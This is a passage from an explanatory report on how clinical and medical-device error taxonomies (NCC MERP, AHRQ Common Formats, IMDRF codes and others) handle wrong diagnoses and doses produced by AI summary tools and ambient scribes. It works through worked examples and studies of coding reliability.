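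Lists of cognitive biases divide the cognitive group more finely. The most influential, by the emergency physician Pat Croskerry (2002), covers 30 biases and mental shortcuts that help doctors work quickly with limited time and resources but sometimes fail. *A Catalogue of Cognitive Dispositions to Respond* describes anchoring as the tendency to lock on to striking features of a case too early and not adjust the first impression when new information arrives. UCSF CODEX's *The Role of Clinical Reasoning in Diagnostic Excellence* describes confirmation bias as misreading the evidence, or steering the tests, to support an existing theory. In premature closure, the doctor treats a working diagnosis as final and stops looking. Graber and colleagues found that this was the most common single cause in their cases, while lack of knowledge was uncommon.

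These codes are based on the habits and limits of the human mind. In an interview with PSNet, AHRQ's patient safety website, Croskerry estimated that an emergency physician works at about 70% of capacity in the last three or four hours of a night shift, and said that clinicians' feelings also cause errors. A hospital can respond with shorter shifts or a second opinion, but fatigue doesn't cause a language model's errors.

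None of the biases described above accounts for the false embolism itself. A doctor who anchors gives too much weight to a real finding, and a doctor with confirmation bias favours some of the available evidence over the rest. The summary tool added evidence that didn't exist, probably by filling a gap with plausible text.

The codes don't fit the doctor's part in this very well either. A previous embolism is a good reason to suspect another, so the doctor reasoned soundly from a false premise. The closest match may be the "context error" in the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory's *Diagnostic Error in Acute Care* (2010), in which a patient's history or previous diagnosis leads the physician to see the case in the wrong context. That describes what happened, but it attributes the error to the doctor's thinking.

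### Bias codes applied to models

Two research teams have nevertheless used bias codes on language models, and both put invented information in a separate category. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 20 difficult blood cancer cases. In each of three rounds, a model had to ask for test results one at a time and commit to a diagnosis and treatment plan. Seventeen models produced full reasoning traces, the working text that some models write before an answer. One of the 17, Claude Opus 4.6, searched all the traces, including its own, for five biases adapted from Croskerry's work and three "process errors", one of which was hallucinated information. One author checked a random sample of 50.

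Claude found errors in 89 of 1,008 evaluations (8.8%). The most common were search satisficing (ending the search after finding one plausible explanation), premature closure and anchoring. Hallucinated information was rare, but this is only weak evidence that it is rare in record summaries, because these models were reasoning about a few results they had just requested, while a summary tool may have to condense years of notes.

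The 8.8% is low, given that fewer than half of the 32 models' diagnoses in each round were fully correct. Claude must have found nothing to code in the traces for many of the wrong or incomplete ones. This was partly by design, since the benchmark already counted missed findings and incomplete investigations elsewhere. But someone who had only the bias codes would have had no explanation for most of the failures.

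The study is also inconsistent about which errors are biases. Its methods section lists search satisficing and premature closure as biases. Its results section describes anchoring as the most frequent bias, although the other two come before it in the list of the most common errors. That makes sense only if the results count those two as process errors instead.

Kenaston, Ayub and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive bias in LLM reasoning compromises interpretation of clinical oncology notes*, built their own taxonomy from mistakes GPT-4 made in 600 responses to questions about 40 breast and pancreatic cancer notes, then tested it on 822 responses about prostate cancer patients. GPT-4 made errors in 23.1% of the responses overall. The taxonomy separates comprehension errors, in which the model extracts the wrong information, from reasoning errors, in which it misinterprets or wrongly connects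 information. Hallucination is a comprehension error, while anchoring and confirmation bias are reasoning errors. Reasoning errors made up 85.4% of all errors. Anchoring, confirmation bias and omission were especially common in recommendations that clinicians rated as potentially harmful.

Two people using this taxonomy agreed very well, with kappa values between 0.85 and 0.89. Their detailed rubric defines errors by features of the text. An error is "anchoring bias" if a wrong step relied too heavily on one piece of information, and "confirmation bias" if the model didn't check that its information suited the question. Coders can apply these tests without guessing at the model's reasoning. AI evaluators did much worse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the human labels on at most 44% of the faulty responses. Braitsch and colleagues used a much newer Claude model, but this result is still a reason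 for caution about bias labels assigned by a model.

A classification can also have no category for invented content. *MedErrBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can find mistakes in clinical text, using ten error types developed with clinicians and organized by medical subject, such as diagnosis, drug treatment and anatomy. None of the ten is for hallucination, although the team used language models to write the test notes and had reviewers remove any hallucinated content. The false embolism might go under diagnosis, but that type covers failing to identify a condition from the patient's presentation, and here there was no earlier presentation to misread.

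### Is a model's "anchoring" a cause?

Anchoring is a proposed cause of doctors' diagnostic errors, in which an early impression changes how the doctor treats later evidence. Braitsch and colleagues make a similar argument about models. Of 323 first-round diagnoses that were wrong or incomplete, 212 were still wrong or incomplete in the third round. But hard cases would produce the same pattern even without anchoring, because a model that can't solve a case at first may not be able to solve it later either.

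The final round also required a more precise answer. In one case, most models correctly diagnosed a bone marrow disorder, then correctly changed the diagnosis to acute myeloid leukaemia when new results came in, but lost marks for leaving out details of the subtype. Braitsch and colleagues treat this kind of failure as anchoring on a level of detail, though few people would say that a doctor who revised a diagnosis this way had anchored.

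The researchers also offer other explanations. Models are worse at using information from the middle of a long text, and they do worse when a task unfolds over many turns. Either problem could leave a diagnosis unchanged even if the first impression had no special influence. The distinction matters because a cause code should help someone choose a remedy. Asking for alternative diagnoses might help with anchoring, while shortening or reordering the input might help if the model had failed to use a result.

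An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by giving a model the same results in different orders, or all at once. If the diagnosis consistently leaned towards the first result, whatever the length of the text, it would be fair to call anchoring a cause, even if the mechanism differed from the one in people. This is plausible, since Braitsch and colleagues cite earlier work showing that cognitive biases can make medical models less accurate. Their own results show a resemblance to anchoring but don't establish the cause.

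Bias codes for doctors' errors often rest on little evidence too. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory matched biases to short event reports. In one, a patient went to an emergency department twice with chest pain and breathlessness, was diagnosed with a respiratory infection each time, and later died of a suspected pulmonary embolism. The reviewers wrote only that the physician "may have anchored", because they couldn't know more from a few lines. An investigator could at least have interviewed the physician. A model's reasoning trace is a poor substitute for an interview because a model's account of its own output is unreliable.

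It would be safer for a reporting system to code what happened in the output, such as "diagnosis unchanged after a conflicting result", and leave the cause open until someone has tested it.

### What the doctor's acceptance leaves out

A simpler approach is to code the embolism case as the doctor's mistake in trusting the summary, since it was the doctor who ordered the scan. Codes for trusting the wrong information already exist, and Mull and Reilly include two in their list of common cognitive errors. One is diagnostic momentum, in which a diagnosis seems more certain each time one clinician passes it to another, and the other is blind obedience, or undue deference to an authority or a technology. Using these codes avoids any argument about whether a model can be biased. They may also lead to useful changes, such as giving doctors more time to check summaries or linking each statement to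 the note it came from.

The doctor's acceptance of the invented finding is worth coding, but if it is the only code, it will hide the fault in the product. Suppose the tool reports a nonexistent embolism in 20 patients across ten hospitals. If each hospital codes only blind obedience or premature closure, the 20 cases will be scattered among ordinary human errors. The hospitals may then send the doctors on a course about cognitive bias while the tool keeps making the same error.

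It can also be unfair to the doctor. A doctor who reads 30 summaries in a shift without checking any will get a code only for the one that turned out to be false, despite behaving the same way each time. Khan and colleagues note that people still blame diagnostic errors on a doctor's skill or intellect, which makes doctors reluctant to report them. They are likely to be even more reluctant if reporting a software fault means recording their own obedience to it.

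Coding only the software would also lose information, because nobody would learn why the doctor didn't check. Graber and colleagues found an average of 5.9 system or cognitive factors in each case that wasn't purely no-fault, so recording both wouldn't be unusual. The embolism case could be coded 2B, with the summary tool named as the source and the doctor's acceptance as a contributing factor.

The source matters most when the doctor does check. Suppose the doctor looks through the record, finds no embolism and orders the heart ultrasound straight away. The tool has made the same error, but no one has reasoned badly, so a form that codes only human acceptance would not record the error.

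## Can medication error taxonomies classify a wrong drug or dose written by AI?

Diagnostic taxonomies are hard to apply to AI partly because they classify errors by why someone reasoned badly. Medication error taxonomies start with simpler facts, such as the drug, the dose and what happened to the patient. The best-known American scheme comes from the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP), a group of professional bodies, regulators and other organisations that first met in 1995.

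NCC MERP's *25 Years of Building Medication Safety* (2020) defines a medication error as a preventable event that harms a patient or results in inappropriate use of a drug, or could do so, while a health professional, patient or consumer has control of the drug. The event may involve professional practice, products, procedures or systems, at any point from prescribing to use. The definition doesn't require a person to have made the mistake, so a wrong dose written by software can count.

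### One wrong dose, several endings

Suppose a doctor sees a patient with diabetes who has developed polymyalgia rheumatica, an inflammatory condition that makes the shoulders and hips stiff and painful. The doctor says they will start "a low dose of prednisolone", a steroid, and means 15 mg a day, but nobody mentions a number. The ambient scribe writes "prednisolone 50 mg daily", and the doctor signs the note at the end of a long clinic and copies the dose into the prescription. The pharmacist sees the diagnosis, thinks 50 mg is far too much for it, and calls the doctor before handing over any tablets.

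NCC MERP's harm index has nine categories, A to I, and NCC MERP also publishes it as a series of yes-or-no questions. Here, an error occurred but didn't reach the patient, so the category is B. If the pharmacist hadn't called, the category would have depended on the remaining questions, which classify the possible outcomes. The meanings below follow the current version of the index (NCC MERP, 2022).

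| Category | Meaning | How the prednisolone case could end |
|---|---|---|
| A | Circumstances that could cause an error | Staff learn that the scribe sometimes adds doses, before it does so in a real note |
| B | An error that didn't reach the patient | The pharmacist calls the doctor |
| C | Reached the patient, no harm | The patient takes 50 mg for two days and is fine |
| D | Needed monitoring to confirm there was no harm, or action to prevent it | The clinic checks the patient's blood sugar for a week, and it stays normal |
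| E | Temporary harm that needed treatment | Blood sugar rises, and the doctor changes the diabetes drugs |
| F | Temporary harm that led to a hospital admission or a longer stay | Blood sugar rises so high that the patient goes into hospital |
| G, H, I | Permanent harm; action needed to sustain life; death | The same crisis with a worse outcome |

The categories would be the same if the doctor had typed "50" by mistake, because the index grades what happened to the patient, regardless of who or what wrote the dose.

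AI drafts can be hard to classify at the lower end of the scale. If the doctor notices the 50 mg in the draft and corrects it before signing, one reviewer may decide that an error occurred and choose B, while another may see an unsigned draft as only a suggestion and choose A. A hospital where doctors correct dozens of drafts a day would need a rule for these cases before its counts of A and B were very useful.

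Omissions are also hard to classify. The index includes a note that an error of omission does reach the patient, which makes sense for a missed dose. But if the AI scribe leaves prednisolone out of the plan and a nurse notices before the patient goes home, the patient hasn't missed anything. A coder who followed the index literally would still have to choose category C or higher.

### What kind of error, and whose?

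NCC MERP's full taxonomy dates from 1999 and has eight headings: patient information, the event, patient outcome, product information, personnel involved, type of error, causes, and contributing factors. The error types include improper dose, which covers the prednisolone case, as well as dose omission and wrong route.

Most wrong drug entries by AI should be as easy to classify. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* describes a test of a scribe that used video as well as sound to record simulated medication histories. The scribe got 46 of 2,160 data points wrong, and 16 of these errors were incorrect drug names, strengths or forms. For example, it recorded a combination of dutasteride and tamsulosin as solifenacin and tamsulosin, and 145 mg of another drug as 160 mg. A coder could classify the first as a wrong drug and the second as a wrong strength without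 knowing anything about language models.

The stage at which the error happened is less clear. Jabin says the taxonomy sorts errors by stage of medication use as well as by severity. Stage isn't one of the eight headings, but the definition lists several stages, and hospital forms often ask reporters to choose from prescribing, transcribing, dispensing, giving and monitoring. "Transcribing" means copying an existing order, so it fits poorly here because nobody had stated a dose to copy, though it seems a natural choice for a scribe. "Prescribing" fits better, since the doctor put 50 mg on the prescription, but it makes the case look like an ordinary prescribing error.

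The personnel heading has a similar effect. Under it, coders record who made the initial error and who perpetuated it (Brixey, Johnson and Zhang, *Evaluating a Medical Error Taxonomy*, 2002). The doctor perpetuated the prednisolone error by signing the note, but no person made the initial error. A coder who has to name somebody will probably name the doctor twice, leaving the scribe out of the coded record.

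### Why was the dose wrong?

The causes heading covers communication, name confusion, labelling and human factors. These groups work much less well for AI errors, because an AI scribe can contribute to the same wrong prescription in several ways that need different remedies.

| How the prescription came to be for 50 mg | Likely cause group | What might prevent a repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor said "fifteen" and the software heard "fifty" | Communication | Better microphones; reading numbers back aloud |
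| Nobody said a dose, and the scribe invented one | Human factors, because the doctor signed it | Software that leaves the dose blank unless someone states it |
| The scribe took the dose from a two-year-old asthma prescription | Communication or human factors | Showing the source and date of anything taken from the record |
| The doctor said "fifteen", the scribe left it out, and a colleague guessed 50 mg | Communication | A warning when a drug in the plan has no dose |

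A count of "communication" errors could include three of these four cases, so a manager reading it wouldn't know which problem to fix. Reading orders back, which NCC MERP has recommended for spoken orders since 2001, is standard advice for the misheard number. It would do little about the old asthma dose if the scribe added that dose after the conversation ended.

The checks that hospitals might run on a scribe's notes have the same limitation. Linking every dose to its source would expose the invented dose, which has no source, but it would make the old asthma dose look well supported. Comparing the note with the transcript wouldn't reveal the misheard number, because both would contain "fifty", so someone would have to listen to the recording to catch it.

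*Transforming Cardiology with AI*, an account of Epic's ambient AI scribe in a cardiology clinic, reports that the scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, Dutch for "plant care", and the heart drug nebivolol into a statement that the patient reported no fun. "Name confusion" is an odd label for these errors because neither output is a drug name. Errors this absurd are easy to spot, but a doctor could easily miss a swap between two real drugs.

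The clinic also caught a draft containing "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient had described their cancer history. The scribe seems to have turned history into an instruction, an error that better microphones wouldn't prevent.

Cause codes that don't fit tend to shift blame to the user, as happened with medical devices long before language models. Brixey and colleagues applied the taxonomy to 71 reports of infusion pump problems that the FDA's database attributed to user error. They could code the human cause in only 36, always as "performance deficit", and had to leave the rest as free text. They argue that this code hides the reasons for the poor performance, so it doesn't help prevent further errors. Twenty-six of the reports recommended more training or reading the manual, while two acknowledged that the pump's design could have contributed.

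The doctor who signed the prednisolone note could easily get the same code and training. Jabin writes that medication taxonomies often divide technology problems into "use error" and malfunction. An AI scribe that writes a fluent note with an invented dose shows its user no sign of malfunction, so "use error" is the likelier code.

### A wrong dose from a chatbot at home

Suppose a parent asks a public chatbot how much liquid paracetamol to give a feverish two-year-old. The chatbot recommends twice the right dose, and the parent gives that amount. England's reporting rules may not cover this, but it is fairly clearly a medication error under NCC MERP's definition, because the event was preventable and led to inappropriate use while the drug was in a consumer's control.

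The definition can be read to cover a general chatbot's errors, even if a chatbot is not part of professional practice or a health care product, procedure or system. It says only that errors "may be related to" these, and its list of examples ends with "use". The broader reading also makes better sense of the word "consumer", since people often take medicines they bought without seeing a professional. In 2003 NCC MERP issued advice on medication errors in schools, day care and prisons, so its interest already extended beyond health care, although that advice was for employees who handle other people's medicines.

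The definition is harder to apply if nobody has the drug yet, as when a person asks about a dose before going to the pharmacy and gets dangerous advice. The definition covers the event once they buy the drug and take too much. If the parent in the example had read the label on the bottle and given the correct dose instead, category B would be a reasonable choice.

The harm index can grade what happens to the child. The taxonomy is less helpful, because a coder would list the parent under its personnel heading. The coder would record the type as an improper dose and the cause probably as a human factor. The chatbot would appear only in the written account, if the parent mentioned it.

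### Studies that borrow the categories

Researchers have started to use NCC MERP's harm categories to grade AI output, but they usually use their own lists of error types. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have classified a set of AI-written medication errors using the whole taxonomy, including causes. *The Risks to Patients Associated with Using Artificial Intelligence Tools*, a 2026 review of the literature on pharmacy practice, found a large gap in research on the specific risks to patients.

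*Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) rates models' answers to patients on a 0-to-5 severity scale whose descriptions draw partly on NCC MERP's categories. Under treatment instructions, "stop your insulin" scores 5 and a suggestion to try a saline rinse scores 1. The scale measures how dangerous the advice is, whether or not anyone follows it.

In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) tested whether language models could detect a larger set of errors. She started with 193 correct runs in which an AI agent, or a script standing in for one, worked with a simulated patient record. From these she made 416 copies, each with one error, such as a dose ten times too high or a skipped laboratory check. Fixed rules assigned each error to one of four harm levels, which she matched to NCC MERP's categories A–B, C–D, E–F and G–I. No clinician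 has reviewed the levels. Because she planted the errors, the counts don't measure how often agents make such errors.

Ghafouri's levels also match NCC MERP's categories less closely than they appear to. Ghafouri's lowest level is for errors with no plausible effect on a patient, while NCC MERP's category B is for errors that didn't reach the patient, even if they could have been fatal. A tenfold overdose that a pharmacist stops is therefore category B in a hospital's records but in the top level, G–I, under Ghafouri's rules. Both ways of grading are useful, but their figures shouldn't be added together.

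*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, on the real records of 277 patients in north-west England and used a different harm scale. The model had to find medication problems and propose what to do, and an experienced clinician checked the results. It identified every patient who had a problem, but got all the problems and the proposed action right in only 46.9% of patients.

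To rate severity, the team adapted WHO's existing harm scale to estimate what would happen if someone followed the model's advice without checking it, but they had to develop their own list of five reasons for the 178 failures they found. One reason was factual error. The others included overconfidence when the facts were uncertain, applying a standard guideline without adjusting it for the patient, and misunderstanding how care works in practice. Failures to account for context outnumbered factual errors by six to one, so a new code for "invented drug or dose" would miss most of the failures in this kind of tool.

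Reviewers may also overlook errors they have no category for. In *Ethical implications of using general-purpose LLMs in clinical settings*, Esmaeilzadeh (2025) had six clinicians rate 90 model answers using traditional criteria such as wrong diagnosis and inappropriate treatment, and they found critical safety concerns in 11. Esmaeilzadeh acknowledges that the clinicians had no training in spotting fabrication and may have missed some.

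### Would one new cause code be enough?

The harm index and the error types already work for the prednisolone case, so the simplest fix would be to add "AI-generated text" to the list of causes. Hospitals could then keep a scheme that has some evidence behind it. *Comparing the usability and reliability* (Taib, McIntosh and Caponecchia, 2012) found that the NCC MERP taxonomy classified medication errors more reliably than a general patient safety taxonomy. The taxonomy is due for an update anyway, because the council revised its harm index in October 2022 but the *Taxonomy of Medication Errors* file on its web page dates from July 2001.

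Adding one code has a good precedent. In 2003, the organisation behind MEDMARX, a large American database of medication errors, added a box for computerised order entry, the software doctors use to type prescriptions. By April 2010, reporters had ticked it in 63,040 of 1.04 million reports. Schiff, Amato and colleagues (2015) could therefore retrieve those reports for *Computerised physician order entry-related medication errors* and have pharmacists read 10,060 of them.

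The team then tried to enter errors like the reported ones into 13 ordering systems, which accepted 298 of 375 wrong orders. A thousandfold overdose of the thyroid drug levothyroxine produced no specific warning in 37.5% of attempts. Without the tick-box, the researchers would have had to search a million reports to find the cases that led them to these faults.

The box every reporter had used to name the software as a cause was much less useful for explaining the errors. Schiff and colleagues could work out the software's role in only 49.8% of the reports they read. They developed 67 codes for why the errors happened, and "unknown" was by far the most common. Two reviewers agreed only moderately on these codes (kappa = 0.58). *Computerized prescriber order entry-related patient safety reports* (2017) later used another 2,522 medication errors to refine the list.

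A single AI code would probably work the same way. Analysts could use it to find the prednisolone case if someone knew an AI scribe had written the dose, but they couldn't use it to work out whether to fix the microphone or the software. A short follow-up question could help them do so, with answers for misheard speech, invented content, old information, an omission, and advice that was wrong for this patient. It would need a "don't know" option because the pharmacist sees only a prescription. A reviewer with access to the recording could fill in the answer later.

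It would be better to record the AI's involvement and the type of error separately than to combine them in a code such as "AI fabrication". *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* compared ward-round records written by two models and by physicians for patients with acute poisoning. Fabrications averaged 0.24 per record for GPT-5.1, 0.26 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and 0.28 for the physicians, with no significant difference. The models omitted information about twice as often as the physicians did. With separate codes, a hospital could make the same comparison for its own medication errors.

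## Do the codes for health software and medical devices fit language models better?

Hospitals and regulators were classifying computer faults long before language models wrote clinical notes. Their schemes cover software, so a coder can record that the false embolism came from a summary tool and the 50 mg of prednisolone from an ambient scribe. Recording what went wrong with the software is harder, because most of the codes describe a malfunction or a user error, and in both examples the tool seemed to be working normally.

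### Health IT in the Common Formats

AHRQ's Common Formats for hospitals combine general questions about every event with modules for particular types of event. Software shares a module with devices and surgical supplies. AHRQ revised that module in 2012 to cover health IT, meaning electronic records, prescribing systems and other clinical software. The nursing home formats also group health IT with devices and supplies.

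The module separates device defects or failures from use errors and also has an option for a combination of the two. The doctor in the embolism case read the summary, as its maker intended, so "use error" would be unfair. "Defect or failure" fits better, but a doctor who sees one false sentence can't tell whether this product has a fault or whether all such products occasionally do this.

Many reporters would never reach that choice. The prednisolone case seems to belong in the medication module, and the embolism case fits the diagnostic safety format that AHRQ released in 2022. The 2012 version also added a module for venous thromboembolism (clots that form in the veins), which reporters could easily choose by mistake when a computer summary reports a clot the patient never had.

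The Common Formats cover "unsafe conditions" as well as incidents and near misses. Unsafe conditions are circumstances that make an event more likely. This category suits AI well because a hospital that noticed its AI scribe adding doses to drafts could report the pattern without waiting for a wrong prescription.

More detailed questions about software would help analysts, but AHRQ made version 2.0 of the hospital formats smaller overall to reduce the burden of reporting. AHRQ also publishes formats for surveillance, in which reviewers search medical records for events. Those reviewers would have trouble spotting the scribe's error, because the false dose is in the record and looks like the doctor's decision.

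### Where the information went wrong

The health informatics researcher Farah Magrabi and colleagues built a more specialised classification from reports of computer problems in health care. It separates technical problems from human ones, then sorts them mainly by whether the information went wrong during input, transfer or output. General faults, such as a system crash, have their own group. Researchers have used the classification in Australia, England and the United States.

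An Australian team later adapted it for medical devices that use machine learning, as language models do. They added three categories: using a device for something its maker rules out, operating it incorrectly, and "algorithm errors", in which the device turns its input into a wrong output.

"Algorithm error" describes the false embolism well, because the summary included an embolism that was not in the record. The scheme also separates some of the possible causes of the scribe's 50 mg entry. A coder could choose an input problem if the software misheard "fifteen", or an algorithm error if it made up the dose. NCC MERP's cause groups don't show the software's role in either case. The right code is less clear for a dose copied from an old asthma prescription, since the scribe's input was accurate but out of date.

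The new category is still broad enough to include both a summary that left out a real embolism and one that invented it. The Australian team also gave each report only one category, based on the root cause the reporter named or the factor that mattered most. Under that rule, a coder who chose "algorithm error" for the prednisolone case would not record that the doctor signed the note. The coder would also need to know what went into the software, and a pharmacist looking at a prescription does not know that.

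### The setting around the software

Health IT safety researchers Dean Sittig and Hardeep Singh proposed a wider scheme in 2010. Their "sociotechnical" model treats the technology and the people around it as one system. Its eight dimensions work better as a checklist for investigators than as codes.

| Dimension | A question about the false embolism |
|---|---|
| Hardware and software | Which model and version wrote the summary? |
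| Clinical content | Did anything in the record suggest an embolism? |
| Human-computer interface | Could the doctor click from the statement to its source? |
| People | Did the doctor know that the tool could invent a diagnosis? |
| Workflow and communication | Did the doctor have time to check before ordering the scan? |
| Internal policies and culture | Did the hospital expect doctors to check summaries? |
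| External rules and pressures | Did anyone outside the hospital have to approve the tool? |
| Measurement and monitoring | Did anyone count false statements in the summaries? |

An investigator who worked through these questions would probably look beyond the doctor's mistake. But the dimensions are poor categories for counting events, because nearly every event involves several of them.

The first two are also harder to tell apart in a language model. In an older prescribing system, programmers write the software and pharmacists supply the dose limits, so someone can find and correct a wrong limit. A language model's medical knowledge and its way of writing come from the same training, so there may be no entry to correct.

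### How device regulators code a problem

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) maintains a shared set of codes for problems with medical devices. The FDA divides its own codes into the same seven categories and maps them to IMDRF's. In a guide to choosing codes, IMDRF (2026) expects every report to carry at least one code from each category. Both example tools might not legally count as medical devices, but if they did, their codes could look like this:

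| What the codes record | False embolism | Prednisolone 50 mg |
|---|---|---|
| Problem seen with the device (A) | Incorrect, inadequate or imprecise result | The same |
| Part involved (G) | Computer software | Computer software |
| Signs and symptoms (E) | None, unless the patient got worse during the delay | None |
| Effect on the patient (F) | Delay to diagnosis; imaging required | No health consequences |
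| Type of investigation (B) | Review of the software's event log | The same |
| Findings and root cause (C and D) | Pending, until the maker investigates | The same |

The codes for the patient work well. "Delay to diagnosis" and "imaging required" together give a fair account of the false embolism's effects, and neither code depends on how the software works.

The problem code is accurate but vague. IMDRF asks coders to choose the most detailed term that fits, and "incorrect result" has a narrower term under it for a false positive. An invented embolism resembles a false positive because the tool reported a disease the patient never had. But IMDRF's example is a false positive from a patient sample, and the summary tool didn't test anything. A coder who chose this term would group the embolism with faulty laboratory tests.

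The dose also has a near match among the FDA's problem codes, listed in CISMeF, a French catalogue of medical terms, as *Dose Calculation Error in Application Program*. The code's definition covers software that a device uses to calculate measurements or quantities. The scribe didn't calculate the 50 mg, so the code's name fits better than its definition.

If no term fits, a coder can choose "Appropriate Term/Code Not Available". IMDRF suggests that anyone who uses this code regularly consider requesting a new term. Manufacturers can also create more detailed terms for their own use, as long as each falls under an existing IMDRF term, and hospitals may do something similar. The maker of an AI scribe could count cases of "invented dose" under "incorrect result", but the regulator would receive only the broader code.

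### When the software works as designed

IMDRF tells coders not to record a device's normal function as a problem. If a pump sounds an alarm because its tank is empty, the alarm isn't a malfunction. In another IMDRF example, someone attaches an automated defibrillator to a collapsed patient. The device correctly classifies each heart signal as one it shouldn't shock, and the patient dies. The maker finds that the device performed as expected, so the report gets the code "No Apparent Adverse Event". The FDA reserves its version of that code for its own staff, because using it would mean that the event wasn't reportable.

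An engineer who examined the scribe might also find no crash, error message or corrupted file, and running the recording through it again might produce a correct note. The engineer would still be wrong to choose "Device Problem Excluded", a finding that IMDRF introduced in 2026 and uses where the analysis rules out a malfunction with high certainty. The scribe's output varies, so one correct note can't provide that certainty.

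Even then, the original problem code would stay on the report. IMDRF wants problem codes to reflect what people observed at the time, whatever the investigation later finds. In its example, a patient monitor reportedly gave no audible alarm, and the alarm code remains even though the manufacturer found no fault. The prednisolone report could therefore end up with "incorrect result", "device problem excluded" and "cause not established". An analyst could find it by searching for incorrect results but would not learn from the codes why the scribe wrote 50 mg.

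The defibrillator gave the right answer and the scribe didn't, so it would be odd to treat both as normal function. The classification depends largely on what the maker intended. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* that many problems with AI devices involve no malfunction in the ordinary sense. Suppose a device gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out not to have it. That case alone can't show a malfunction, because the device also gave a 20% chance of no disease. Finding one would require comparing the device's predictions with the outcomes of many patients, but the FDA's system collects reports one event at a time.

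The false embolism is easier to judge than a risk estimate because the record either mentions an embolism or doesn't. One case can therefore show that the sentence is false, but not that the product failed to perform as intended. A maker might sell the tool as a source of drafts that contain occasional errors and that a doctor must check. One false sentence would then be normal performance, and only an increase in false sentences, perhaps after an update, would count as a fault.

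### Where AI appears in the codes

At least two IMDRF codes mention AI, and both concern causes. One records that a problem was found with AI training or validation, and the other records the conclusion that this problem was the root cause. IMDRF's guide illustrates both codes with an AI program that checks chest X-rays for pneumonia. The program misses a case in a 73-year-old with chronic lung disease, who ends up in intensive care. The maker discovers that the training data contained too few elderly patients with other illnesses.

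The problem code for this event is "False Negative Result", which doesn't distinguish it from a laboratory test that missed an infection. AI appears only in the codes for the maker's findings and conclusion. During the investigation, those fields can show that the results are pending, and if the maker never establishes the cause, AI may never appear in the codes. The fault appeared only in version 2.3, after an update meant to improve the detection of other conditions, but IMDRF's suggested codes don't record the update.

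The FDA has the same root-cause code. According to CISMeF's *Cause Traced to Artificial Intelligence Training/Validation Process*, it covers problems with the process or datasets used to train or validate an AI system. Training arguably contributes to every invented diagnosis. But the summary tool might also have invented the embolism because its developers had changed its instructions, the kind of change that increased major hallucinations in Asgari and colleagues' study. "Cause Traced to Device Design" would fit that cause better, but a search for the AI codes would miss a report coded that way.

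The latest revision did little to change this. IMDRF's *Adverse Event Terminology* (2026) counts 43 changes to the device problem codes. According to the release notes from IMDRF (2026), all 43 modified existing terms, including the main heading for software problems. Requests for the next round closed on 1 September 2026. If nobody had requested a term for invented text by then, it will probably have to wait for a later round.

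Another new guidance document, from the international standards body ISO (2026), covers risk management for medical devices that use machine learning, but it explicitly excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI.

### What MAUDE contains about AI devices

Researchers have tested the device codes on real reports by searching MAUDE, the FDA's public database. They can't filter it for AI, so they usually start with a list of AI products and search for each product's name and maker.

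The Australian team that adapted Magrabi's classification began with 508 devices from published lists. They searched for reports from January 2015 to October 2021, then checked approval documents and marketing material to confirm that each device used machine learning. This left 266 reports about 25 devices. Two investigators classified each report separately, then agreed on a category.

Most of the reports had little to do with AI. One model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of them, and its typical problems were mechanical, such as parts that moved unexpectedly. Overall, 82% of the reports concerned faults in capturing data, and only 25 reports (9%) described an algorithm error. Algorithm errors made up at most 30% of the 82 reports that did not involve the mammography machine.

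Problems with how people used the devices were rare but more often harmful than problems with the devices themselves. Patients came to harm in ten of the 18 reports about use problems (56%), compared with 13% of the reports about device problems (relative risk 4.2, 95% confidence interval 2.5 to 7).

In five of the use problems, people who were having a heart attack checked themselves with a home heart monitor, which showed a normal heart rhythm. At least one of them delayed seeking help. The monitor detects rhythm disturbances but can't detect heart attacks, as its instructions explain, so the maker attributed the events to use error. The readings may have been correct, and a chatbot's true but incomplete answer about chest pain could mislead someone in the same way. "Use error" would then be a poor description of the problem, because the user did what most people would do with a reassuring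 answer.

Handley and colleagues (2024) reviewed reports about AI devices and judged that 25.2% might be related to the AI. Many reports lacked the detail needed to tell, so the true share is uncertain.

Babic and colleagues studied a larger group, analysing the 823 devices they could out of about 950 AI devices the FDA had authorised by August 2024. These 823 devices had 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a home blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports. Their makers may be more careful about reporting, and nobody can compare the products' safety without knowing how often people use each one.

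The event types in these reports were often misleading. The FDA's system has three main types (malfunction, injury and death), and 91% of the reports were labeled malfunctions. Some of the glucose monitor's "malfunctions" were users' mistakes, such as using expired test strips. Both deaths in the dataset involved users of this monitor, but one report was later clarified to say the death was unrelated to the device, and in the other case there was no sign that the device had played a part.

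Babic and colleagues also object to the label "injury" on a report about software that analyses heart scans. The patient received a falsely reassuring result and later needed urgent treatment, but the maker traced the error to a human analyst. The researchers consider the label inaccurate because the device itself didn't cause the harm. This is debatable because the patient still received a wrong result from the product. With a separate code for the source of the error, the report could still be classified as an injury without blaming the software.

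The 943 reports lacked information more often than reports about other devices. None of them gave the event's location, compared with about 10% of device reports in general, and 32% lacked the date, compared with 21.9% in general. These gaps matter more for AI because the same product can perform well in one hospital and badly in another with different patients.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used IMDRF's codes in the most recent analysis, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. They combined MAUDE reports on 903 devices with manufacturers' safety notices from 18 European countries, sorted the problems under IMDRF's 27 main headings, and counted the devices with at least one problem of each kind. Software problems affected 38 devices, usage problems 31 and output problems 26. They found nothing in either source for 826 devices.

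Two people independently coded the European notices and agreed well, with a kappa of 0.80, so the main headings seem fairly reliable. The headings are also very broad. Ren and colleagues describe the software heading as covering both written programs and AI systems, so a frozen screen and an invented diagnosis could both come under it.

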